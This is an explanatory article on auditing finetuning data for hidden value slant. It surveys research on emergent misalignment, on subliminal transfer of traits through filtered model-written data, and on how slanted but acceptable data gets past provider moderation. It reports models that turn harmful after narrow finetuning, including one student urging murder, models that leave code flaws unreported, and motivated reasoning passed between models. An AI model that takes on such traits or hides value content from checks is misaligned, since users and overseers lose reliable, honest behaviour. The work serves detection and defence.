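# Auditing Finetuning Data for Hidden Value Content

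## How adaptation data is made and why moderation cannot see slant

Auditing finetuning data for hidden value content means searching a language model's training examples, before they are used, for political, moral or scientific leanings that ordinary content screening misses. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Few organisations build one from scratch. Most take a model that a developer such as OpenAI or Google has already trained and train it a little further on a smaller dataset, so that it answers in their style, handles their products or follows their policies. This further training is called finetuning, and the examples make up the adaptation dataset.

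Such a dataset is worth auditing because it can carry an outlook along with the house style. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible economics answers and found that the model's answers also shifted on criminal justice and the environment. Their datasets had all passed OpenAI's moderation.

### What finetuning changes

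A model's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable it makes each possible next piece of text. In supervised finetuning, the default method, every example pairs a prompt with the response that the organisation wants. Training then adjusts the weights, in the words of Google Cloud, to "minimize the difference between its predictions and the actual labels", the labels being the responses in the dataset. Written out, training pushes down the quantity

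$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the prompt in example $i$, $y_i$ for its response, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to that response. The important part is the sum. Each example pulls the weights towards making its own response likelier, and where the model ends up depends on all the pulls together. Nothing in the formula separates the parts of a response that the organisation cares about (the right fee, the right form) from the parts nobody thought about, such as whom the answer blames for the fee.

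Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that trains a small correction to the weights instead of changing all of them. This saves money, but it doesn't confine the training's effects to one subject, because the corrected weights process every later prompt.

Finetuning also takes little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Microsoft suggests starting with 50, though it calls hundreds or thousands of examples best practice.

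In preference data, each prompt comes with two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Microsoft recommends for matching a customer's "own style, preferences, or safety requirements". The value content of a supervised pair (whatever expresses or implies a view of what is good, fair, trustworthy or important) is in the response, but in preference data much of it is in the choice between responses. Both responses may be accurate and polite, and training still strengthens whatever regularly separates chosen responses from rejected ones, including habits that the annotators could not have described.

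Several services also sell reinforcement finetuning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts. The grader can carry as much value content as the data, and an auditor who reads only the dataset would miss the grader's content.

### Where the examples come from

OpenAI suggests building a dataset from historical, expert or logged data. For a typical company, this means help pages, product terms and policy manuals that someone turns into questions and answers, plus transcripts of staff dealing with customers. The company can also pay contractors to write answers to a brief, or buy a ready-made set from a supplier. All of these sources can introduce slant. Transcripts preserve the service team's habits, including ones the company has since tried to drop. Contractors follow the brief, and where it leaves something open, they rely on their own sense of a good answer. A supplier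 may have built its set for another client in another country.

The company can also have a stronger model write the answers. OpenAI describes refining a prompt for a large model until its output meets the company's criteria, saving the outputs, and finetuning a smaller model on the ones that fit. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* calls the larger model the "teacher" and the smaller one the "student". Microsoft offers to generate a dataset for customers who have none.

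When a model generates the training data, one paragraph of instructions shapes every answer, and that paragraph need not look political. Graham and colleagues made their right-leaning economics set by giving Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, a prompt describing an economist whose framework emphasises market efficiency. The prompt forbade partisan vocabulary and any mention of parties or politicians. The researchers then checked by hand that the answers were factually defensible and on topic, and ran a keyword filter as a second check on topic. A careful company would do much the same, and its reviewers would probably find little to remove.

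### The bank example

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant to guide customers through its products. It assembles 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, all of which pass moderation. Of these, 1,600 come from old chat logs, 700 from help pages and product terms, 500 from contractors and 1,200 from a stronger model.

Three thousand of the pairs deal with matters like branch hours and lost cards. The other 1,000 deal with financial trouble, such as a missed payment, an unplanned overdraft or a loan that has become too big to repay. The answers to these have to stress either the customer's responsibility (stance A) or the lender's (stance B).

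Suppose a customer missed a loan payment because their wages came late. A stance A answer explains the late fee, points to the payment date in the agreement and suggests keeping a small reserve in the account. A stance B answer explains the same fee, adds that the bank should have offered a payment date after payday, and gives the steps for moving the date and asking for the fee back. Both answers are accurate and courteous, and a reasonable bank could send either. But the bank doesn't know how many of its 1,000 answers are of each kind. Reading the whole dataset at two minutes a pair would take one person more than 130 hours, and they would also have to keep count of each kind.

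### What the finetuning services check

The bank has fewer places to take its data than it had a year ago. OpenAI is closing its self-serve finetuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never finetuned a model there have been unable to start. Since 2 July, the same has applied to organisations that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to finetune on 6 January 2027, although existing finetuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

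The other large providers continue to offer finetuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised finetuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026. Microsoft lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for finetuning, along with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) such as Llama 3.3 70B. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers finetuning of Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, its service for ready-made models. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), SageMaker AI, a second Amazon service, now offers both supervised and preference training for more open-weight models.

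Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes screening both before and after training. Before training, an automatic check scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if the check finds such content above a set severity. The check works line by line. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) quoted an error message that gave "violence (70)" as the reason for failure and listed samples of harmful lines by line number. Ayala's organisation needed those lines because it was training a classifier. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model, scores them on the same four categories, and records a single result, either deployable or not deployable.

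OpenAI also screens the training file. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* on its developer forum, a user posted the rejection message, which gives two possible reasons, "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or an attempt to create outputs that violate them. The first depends on the number of violating examples. The second could involve judging the file as a whole, but still only for prohibited content.

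After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail. Most of the categories cover familiar harms, such as harassment, illicit acts and self-harm. The closest to the bank's problem is "propaganda", which OpenAI defines as "Praise or assistance for ideology that violates our policies", but an ordinary view about who should bear the cost of a missed payment would not violate those policies. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model suits their use.

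Less is public about screening at AWS and Google Cloud. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms, and recommends removing content that conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies. Google Cloud documents limits on file size, example length and number of examples for Gemini tuning but doesn't describe a content check, though Google may still run one. If a bank trains a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, no provider screens the data, so the bank has to build any checks itself.

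These checks are narrow. Graham and colleagues deliberately filled a set of 100 food-safety answers with pseudoscience, and it also passed OpenAI's screening. The screening tests for prohibited content, and a false claim about food is not necessarily prohibited.

### Why a test of single items misses slant

A stance is the position that a text takes on a stated question. In the bank's case, the question is who is responsible when a customer's finances go wrong. A dataset is slanted when its distribution of stances, framings or omissions departs from a stated reference standard, which is a distribution or written policy that the auditor has chosen for comparison. A single answer can take a stance, but it cannot be slanted in this sense, just as one toss cannot show that a coin is biased.

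Item-level moderation checks each example by itself for prohibited content. Suppose the bank had both a stance A and a stance B answer for each of its 1,000 sensitive questions, and all 2,000 answers passed. Picking one answer per question gives $2^{1000}$ possible datasets, ranging from all A to all B. The filter returns the same result for every dataset, 1,000 passes, so counting failures or setting a threshold for them doesn't help. But training adds up the effects of the examples, so these datasets move the weights in very different directions.

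The bank could tighten the filter to reject stance B answers. An evenly balanced dataset would then fail too, while the all-A dataset would pass, so the filter would enforce a slant toward A instead of detecting slant.

In preference data, a filter that checks responses one by one also misses any slant that comes from which responses are labeled "chosen" and which "rejected". If every response in a dataset passes the filter, every response will still pass after the two labels are swapped throughout, because the texts haven't changed, even though training now pushes the model in the opposite direction.

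An auditor measures slant roughly by having software label each answer A or B and then adding up the labels. Because this method detects slant from the total, it requires a question to label by and a standard to compare the total against. A general moderation service has neither for the bank's data.

OpenAI and Microsoft also test the finished model. These tests measure behaviour that the whole dataset produced, so in principle they could detect the effect of a slant. But they test for categories such as violence, hate and self-harm, so an assistant that tells every struggling customer to budget better can still get a perfect score.

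### Four forms that a reader can find

Slant can lie in what the data covers, how it describes things, what it leaves out, and which views keep company with which tone. In the bank's data the four might look like this:

- Selection of topics: there are 200 questions about avoiding late fees and none about complaining when the bank has charged one wrongly.
- Framing: answers about missed payments nearly always open with what the customer should have done.
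- Omission: answers about overdraft charges state the charge correctly and never mention that the customer can ask for a refund.
- Correlation between a style and a view: the warm, informal answers mostly take stance B, and the clipped, formal ones mostly take stance A.

No single pair in the bank's file would look wrong for any of these reasons, because every answer has to open with something and leave something out. An omission becomes a slant when the same fact is missing every time it would have been relevant. When the slant comes from which questions were selected, the evidence is the questions nobody wrote, and a filter can't reject a question that isn't in the file.

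Graham and colleagues built realistic datasets that contain three of the four. For framing, they wrote 50 workplace answers in the polished voice of a human-resources consultant. These answers recast individual complaints as structural problems and centre the affected employee's point of view. Their 50 pieces of supplement marketing show omission, or at least heavy selective emphasis. Every claim has research behind it and every dose falls within the studied range, but the text favours whatever helps sell the product and ends by urging the reader to buy. They did not test topic selection in their main economics data, because the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions answer the same 200 questions.

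Their examples of style are the hardest for an auditor to deal with. In one dataset the researchers kept accurate food-safety content and changed only the voice, to that of "a polished wellness publication" that sorts food into pure and compromised. The bank's auditor can find the link between warmth and stance B by comparing the bank's own answers, but nothing in the food data pairs the wellness voice with a false belief. That association comes from the other text on which the original model trained. The same is true of their musical-taste data, in which some answers recommend country music and others pop, indie and hip-hop. Six independent judges, labelling blind, confirmed that the two sets read as right-coded and left-coded, but a keyword search for politics would find nothing because neither set mentions a party, a politician or a policy.

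## How narrow, acceptable data changes a model's wider outlook

Researchers deliberately changed models' values with very small datasets before they studied how this could happen by accident. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI wrote down positions on eight categories of sensitive subjects, such as that attractiveness is subjective, and finetuned GPT-3 to express them. Their dataset had 80 questions, which a professional writer answered in 40 to 340 words each. Only 10 dealt directly with the sensitive subjects. The other 70 covered broad matters like history, technology and why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, though the researchers checked that those answers fitted the positions too.

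Human raters scored how well each answer matched the positions, without knowing which model had written it. The finetuned models did better than the original ones in every category, and the effect grew with model size. Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that they had not selected for any stance. On a measure of toxic language, the control models scored between the original models and those trained on the values data, so some of the improvement probably came from finetuning on decent prose of any kind. Training on the values data removed many of the slurs that the original models attached to social groups, but it had the side effect of replacing them with new associations, such as "Tomboy" for women and "Intelligence" for Jewish people.

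Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested how finetuning affects a model's answers on subjects that the training data leaves out. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics, including guns, immigration, race and science. They then finetuned GPT-3.5 and the small open-weight Llama-2-7B on 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other topics. GPT-4 labelled the finetuned models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), so a model's average could move by at most 2.

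Both models moved in the trained direction on most topics, and some rightward shifts came close to the maximum. Finetuning on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science. A hundred examples were enough to move a model across topics, and the effect persisted when slanted examples made up only 2% of the training data. (In the hypothetical bank's file, a quarter of the examples deal with financial trouble.) GPT-4 wrote and graded the answers, which is a weakness, but human annotators and two other models largely agreed with its labels. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) finetuned three other models towards positions across the political spectrum, which moved them much more than explicit prompts did.

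These datasets were partisan on purpose, however, and dealt with contested political questions. A reviewer at a bank would probably notice.

### What acceptable data did to GPT-4.1

Graham and colleagues used data that a reviewer might well approve. Their datasets were small: 200 economics questions, 100 or 150 on music, 100 on food safety, 62 on practical finance and 50 on workplace policy. For each economics question, Claude wrote the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers in a single call, so that they would differ in little besides stance. The researchers judged these answers defensible, but they don't report asking an outside economist to confirm this.

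The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset, then asked the original model and each adapted (finetuned) model about 500 questions. Another copy of GPT-4.1 served as an LLM judge, a language model that scores text by a written rubric. It scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The value shift is the change in average score from the original model to the adapted one.

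The right-leaning economics data shifted the model by −0.186 and the left-leaning data by +0.168. The original model averaged about 0.58, a little left of the midpoint, and the right-leaning data moved it to about 0.39, a slightly greater distance to the right. The practical finance sets, with answers on topics such as portfolio allocation and pricing strategy, shifted the model by −0.135 and +0.131. The 50 workplace answers shifted it by +0.152, about 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics set.

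The shifts reached well beyond the training topics. In a fuller run with five answers per question, the right-leaning economics data moved answers on criminal justice by −0.32, on the environment by −0.25 and on consumer preferences by −0.18. Answers to questions with no plausible political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by only −0.02. The musical-taste data recommending country music moved answers on criminal justice by −0.30 and on education by −0.32.

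All these answers came from Claude, so Graham and colleagues also tried human-written questions and answers from the websites of right-leaning and left-leaning think tanks. The shifts were smaller, at −0.07 and +0.11. This material is openly about policy, so it is a weaker test of spread, but it shows that the effect doesn't depend on machine-written text.

### Extreme answers and the part played by tone

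Some answers were much worse than the averages. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 questions that invite far-right views and 85 that invite far-left ones. Some adapted models asserted genetic differences in intelligence between racial groups, and others argued that political violence is necessary. On the far-right questions, extremity (scored from 0 to 1) rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.28 after training on right-leaning economics and 0.65 after training on the country-music data.

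But the *balanced* economics data also produced a score of 0.28. A rerun with more answers per question separated the two sets, at 0.40 for right-leaning and 0.29 for balanced, against 0.14 for the original model. But the balanced data, which was meant to take no side, still produced more than half the rise seen with the right-leaning data. The rubric measures how firmly an answer pushes back, so a neutral reply to a bigoted question scores around 0.5, and some of the apparent extremism may come from the model no longer objecting to such questions.

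The food-safety data raises a similar difficulty. Training on accurate answers in a wellness magazine's voice moved the model by 0.2 to 0.5 towards credulous thinking, depending on the topic. Scores on the jigsaw-type questions also moved by 0.27, which suggests that the judge was partly scoring the voice. The result on dangerous delusions is harder to dismiss. When users described plans such as stopping their insulin, the score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The right-leaning practical finance data lowered it more, to 0.51, but the academic version of the same outlook raised it to 0.82, so the data's politics can't explain the difference.

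Graham and colleagues tested the effect of tone by rewriting the economics answers in the friendly style of a chat assistant while keeping every argument. According to the judge, this weakened the shift, especially on the right, but the other tests gave different results. The table shows how far each economics dataset moved the model, and in which direction.

| Test | Right-leaning, academic tone | Right-leaning, assistant tone | Balanced, academic tone | Left-leaning, academic tone |
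|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (scale 0 to 1) | 0.20 right | 0.13 right | 0.05 right | 0.20 left |
| Choice between two answers (share of left-coded choices) | 0.27 right | 0.37 right | 0.10 right | 0.16 left |
| Political Compass, economic axis (−10 to +10) | 4.4 right | 9.8 right | 4.9 right | 1.6 left |
| OpinionsQA (closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans) | 0.04 right | 0.05 right | 0.01 right | 0.03 left |
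| LLM judge, Gemma-3 12B instead of GPT-4.1 | 0.04 right | not reported | 0.06 right | 0.09 left |

When the model had to pick one of two answers, or agree or disagree with fixed statements, the assistant tone made the right-leaning data more effective. The bank would be wrong to assume that a warm house style weakens the stances in its answers.

The balanced data moved the model to the right on every test, and on two of them it did so more than the right-leaning data. The most likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already leaned somewhat left on these tests, so even-handed textbook answers pulled it towards the middle. By the judge's rubric, the adapted model was more neutral than before. Whether this shift is a fault depends on the reference standard, but an organisation can't assume that balanced content will leave a model's outlook unchanged. The shift almost vanished (to −0.02 and −0.01) in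 the assistant-tone and practical finance versions of the balanced data.

### How strong the evidence is

Three other judge models rescored the same economics answers. Their results correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 or better, and they agreed on the direction of at least 97% of the statistically significant shifts. They agreed less on size, with estimates of the right-leaning shift ranging from 0.14 to 0.21. This is good evidence that the answers really differ, but not that a second training run would give the same result. Graham and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so their confidence intervals account only for the choice of questions.

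The effect was much smaller on Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google. The training settings may explain some of the gap. The researchers trained Gemma-3 with low-rank adaptation, and when they doubled the rank, which sets how large a correction the method can learn, the left-leaning shift grew from 0.06 to 0.09.

The shifts on OpinionsQA also look tiny because the benchmark's scale is compressed. It uses 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to measure how closely a model's answers match those of different groups. Democrats and Republicans answer many of these questions alike, so even a very partisan model would be fairly close to both. The original model was 0.047 closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The right-leaning data removed most of that lean by bringing the model closer to Republicans, while its closeness to Democrats barely changed.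 These figures are averages, and the results varied widely by topic. On the 2020 gun-policy questions, the left-leaning model was 0.21 closer to Democrats and the right-leaning one 0.03 closer to Republicans, but on trust in science the two hardly differed.

### A study that found no difference

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It reports that finetuning changes a model's political scores whether or not the training text is about politics.

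The Political Compass is a test that gives an economic and a social score based on agreement or disagreement with 62 statements. Kamal and colleagues finetuned each of four open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. They then ran the test with ten prompt wordings and several settings for generating text, which gave 2,693 completed tests.

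The effects of neutral and political data did not differ consistently across models and tasks. For Llama 3, neutral data significantly changed the social score in all four tasks and political data in three. For Falcon 3, neutral data changed the economic score in one task and political data in two. The effects did differ sharply in some cases, such as the classification task, where political data clearly moved Gemma's social score and neutral data barely did.

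One possible explanation is that the Political Compass is a bad instrument, and another is that slanted data has less effect than Graham and colleagues report. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Kamal and colleagues found that rewording the prompt significantly changed the economic scores of all four models. Graham and colleagues used one wording and counted only the most likely answer to each statement, so a small change in probability can flip an answer and move the score a long way. That may be why balanced data moved the score by almost five points. The forced choice between two answers was also sensitive to the order of the options. When the right-coded option was always listed first, the right-leaning data produced a shift of 0.38, which fell to 0.27 when the researchers averaged over both orders.

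Most of the conflict, though, probably comes from what the two groups compared. Kamal and colleagues sorted their datasets by subject and counted how often scores moved, regardless of direction. A collection of political news can have no overall slant if it contains as many left-leaning stances as right-leaning ones. Graham and colleagues used datasets that contain left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions. On the same test, their two economics models ended up 6 points apart on the economic axis, and their two musical-taste models ended up 13 points apart. So the test can detect one-sided data, even if it is a rough measure of it.

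The null result still matters for audit design. If finetuning on almost anything can move the score, a difference between the original and finetuned models is not enough to show that the values in the data caused it. The auditor also needs to know how comparable neutral data would have affected the score, which is why Solaiman and Dennison trained their control models. For the same reason, the most convincing result in the economics experiments is the gap of 0.40 between the left-trained and right-trained models. Any effects of finetuning that don't depend on stance should be about equal in both models, so they mostly cancel out.

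Research on harmful training data has similar measurement problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the single rate of bad behaviour usually given depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that a low rate can hide a substantial change in one behaviour. An auditor who reports one average political score could miss a change in the same way.

### Why a shift would spread

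Graham and colleagues write on their 2026 workshop poster that they don't really know the mechanism yet. The main candidate explanations come from work on *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found that finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and another group of co-authors showed that harmless material, such as an outdated classification of birds, can also unexpectedly change the identity a model presents.

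One explanation is that finetuning brings out a persona, roughly the kind of writer who would have produced the training examples. It works like this:

1. A language model's first training covers text by a huge variety of people. Predicting that text well requires picking up which opinions, tastes and turns of phrase tend to occur together.
2. Finetuning then makes, say, 200 free-market economics answers more probable. It could do this by changing the model's answer to each economic question separately. It could also strengthen whatever inside the model already corresponds to a free-market economist, which makes all 200 answers likelier at once. Graham and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues which found that the broad change is the easier solution.
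3. The data contains nothing that confines this change to economics. When a user asks about prisons, the adapted model produces the kind of answer that such an economist would probably write.

There is some direct evidence for this. Researchers have found patterns in models' activations (the numbers inside a model as it processes a text) that correspond to an "evil" persona, and adjusting these patterns can increase or reduce bad behaviour. The political results also look more like specific characters than positions on a single left-right scale. For example, data in the voice of a snobbish classical-music professor moved the model to the right on personal relationships but slightly to the left on the environment.

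Other results fit less well. After training on right-leaning economics, the model chose starboard over port 58% of the time, compared with 47% before, though right-leaning economic views give no obvious reason to prefer starboard. Graham and colleagues suggest that this effect may be a shallow association between words, so there may be more than one mechanism.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the persona account is misleading and that misalignment spreads through ordinary learning, which depends on how similar a new question is to the training data. Before finetuning, they recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test questions, then measured how far each test question lay from the average of the training prompts. They then finetuned the model on harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and scored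 its answers for "evilness".

Misbehaviour was milder on questions further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well the method works by a little, since Li and colleagues grouped questions into bins before comparing them and reported the best-performing layer of each model. But the correlation was close to zero before finetuning, so the pattern comes from the training.

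Two further experiments count against the idea that finetuning switches on a general evil persona. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misbehaviour fell by about half on average. They also told the original models to act evil. Those models misbehaved even more on average, but with no consistent relation to distance (the correlation was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another). If finetuning just switched on the same persona, finetuning and direct instruction should produce similar patterns.

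The two accounts are more compatible than the paper's title suggests. Li and colleagues argue against one all-purpose persona, whereas the economics and music results suggest many specific ones. The implied writer may determine what the shifted answers express, while similarity to the training data determines which topics shift. Nobody has tested this on political slant. The economics results fit it only loosely, because right-leaning data moved answers on criminal justice (−0.32) at least as much as answers to new economics questions (−0.23). However, the confidence intervals overlap, and questions about prisons may be closer to economic policy in a model's activations than they seem to a reader.

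Because of this uncertainty, it makes sense for the bank to test the adapted model on topics both close to and far from the training data. If similarity matters most, changes are most likely to appear in other advice about money, such as rent arrears or a loan to a relative, when the questions use the same format as the training data. If the persona matters most, a file full of stern answers about missed payments could also change what the model writes about welfare or criminal sentencing.

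A few corrective examples may not fix the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to undo the damage from harmful finetuning almost immediately. The researchers later found that much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. Once they evened out the lengths, the same models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. In the political case, mixing in an equal amount of generic data weakened the shifts but did not remove them.

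### A case from a leading developer

Part of Claude Opus 4.7's training covered business skills and how to withstand adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that act against the model's interests. Anthropic found that this training, though useful, had contributed to misbehaviour, and left it out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model became markedly more honest when working as an agent. For example, it was less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. It also did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine company for a year and negotiates with suppliers. Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at its highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

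These two results don't isolate the effect of the business data, since the two versions differ in other ways. The removal is still notable, because a company would have good reason to want a model that negotiates hard and is difficult to cheat.

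## Value signals that reading the data does not reveal

A patient reader who compared enough of the bank's answers about missed payments could work out who usually gets the blame in them. But some training data can give a model a preference or an outlook that the text doesn't seem to express at all. This risk is mainly in data that another model wrote, which includes at least 1,200 of the bank's 4,000 pairs.

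### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they finetuned a student model, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Cloud and colleagues use the term subliminal learning for the passing of a trait from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait. It also happened when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

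Harmful traits transferred in the same way. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from the output of a misaligned teacher (one that tends to give harmful answers), but the student trained on it still became misaligned. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who was fed up with their husband.

Cloud and colleagues list the simplicity of the traits they studied, such as a fondness for owls, as a limitation. A view about who should bear the cost of a late fee is more complex. There is some evidence on political traits. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes work by Conmy in which political censorship passed from teacher to student even after filtering had removed the documents that obviously displayed it.

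The bank's 1,200 examples may be too few for the purest form of subliminal learning. Demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out.

The training method can matter even more. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full finetuning, which changes all the weights, and 87% of the time after the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of low-rank training. Feng and colleagues disagree, because full finetuning also passed the trait on once they supplied far more data. The dispute matters little for the bank, because LoRA is the cheap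 and common option and OpenAI doesn't publish how its own service finetunes models.

### Many small correlations

How can numbers carry a preference for owls? One explanation, from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, starts from how an instruction changes the probability of a response. Let $s$ be a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message), $p$ the user's prompt and $r$ the response. The central claim is that

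$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r),\ \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle$$

The left side is how much more likely the instruction makes the response. On the right, $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ is a vector for the difference between having the instruction and having none, and $\psi(p,r)$ is a vector for the training example. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point partly the same way. The relation is called log-linear because log-probabilities behave approximately like an inner product of two vectors. The researchers support this approximation with earlier measurements on real models.

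In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that a teacher told to love owls tends to write the numbers that its instruction makes slightly more likely, so most of its examples have a small positive product with the owl direction. Finetuning responds to the sum of the example vectors. In that sum, the unrelated parts largely cancel and the small shared part accumulates, so the student behaves as if it had received the instruction itself.

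Some invented figures show why reading fails here. Suppose a hidden instruction made each of the bank's 1,200 model-written answers just 5% more likely. Nobody could see that in any one answer. But the increases in log-probability add up to about 59, so the whole batch is more than $10^{25}$ times more likely with the instruction than without it. An auditor who had the teacher model and guessed the right instruction could detect this easily, but the calculation can't be done without a candidate instruction to test. Some methods of forecasting a dataset's effects use this idea.

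This account also predicts that data can teach a trait even if no model wrote the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that a subset of an ordinary preference dataset can teach a trait even when the examples have no visible connection to it. In one case, models trained on English-only text began answering in another language. So the bank needs to know which models ranked or selected its examples as well as which models wrote them.

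### A direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the activations instead. A steering vector is a direction that, when added to a model's activations, pushes its behaviour towards some trait. They computed one vector for the teacher's instruction and another for what the student learned:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

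$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is the original model's activations, $h_1$ is the student's, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training prompts $x$. The first vector is the average change caused by the instruction, and the second is the average change caused by finetuning. If the student is learning to imitate the instruction's effect, the two should point the same way. The cosine of the angle between them measures this, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation. The cosine rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher.

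Blank and colleagues then removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers. The student picked up almost nothing, even though the teacher still had its instruction. Undoing the student's change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The vectors also helped predict which traits would pass to the student. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to the original model never made it favour the animal, and students didn't learn to favour those animals either.

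Blank and colleagues say that one vector doesn't fully explain the effect, and they worked mostly with simple preferences that came from a system prompt. Still, their account explains why filtering fails. A steering vector changes what a model says about owls, but it also has meaningless side effects, such as slightly different choices of numbers. Filtering removes the text about owls but leaves these side effects, and a student built from the same model can reproduce them most easily by learning the vector.

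### Teachers and students from different families

The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether traits pass between unrelated models. If the traces are side effects of one model's internal arrangement, they should have little effect on a model with a different arrangement. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model, and Blank and colleagues found that vectors from OLMo, an open model, made number sequences written by another model, Qwen, harder to predict. If, as in the log-linear account, different models represent examples in roughly similar ways, traits should sometimes pass between them.

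Later work has found transfer between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer through number sequences between small Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture. Feng and colleagues also found transfer, but it was weak. Aden-Ali and colleagues found effects in preference data that carried across model families, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found the same.

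For number sequences, a shared origin still makes a large difference. The bank's data is prose, which can convey more meaning. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a preference passed between different models through answers to ordinary instructions, even after a filter had removed every reference to the preferred thing. Later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and LLM judges could often identify. These traces may explain why this kind of data can transfer a preference across model families. They also mean that careful reading can sometimes detect a preference that a filter missed.

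Habits of reasoning can also pass between model families. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, koghuashvili (2026) trained students on the reasoning and answers of a model that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Students from three families became motivated reasoners too. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so a reviewer checking for rule violations would have found nothing to reject.

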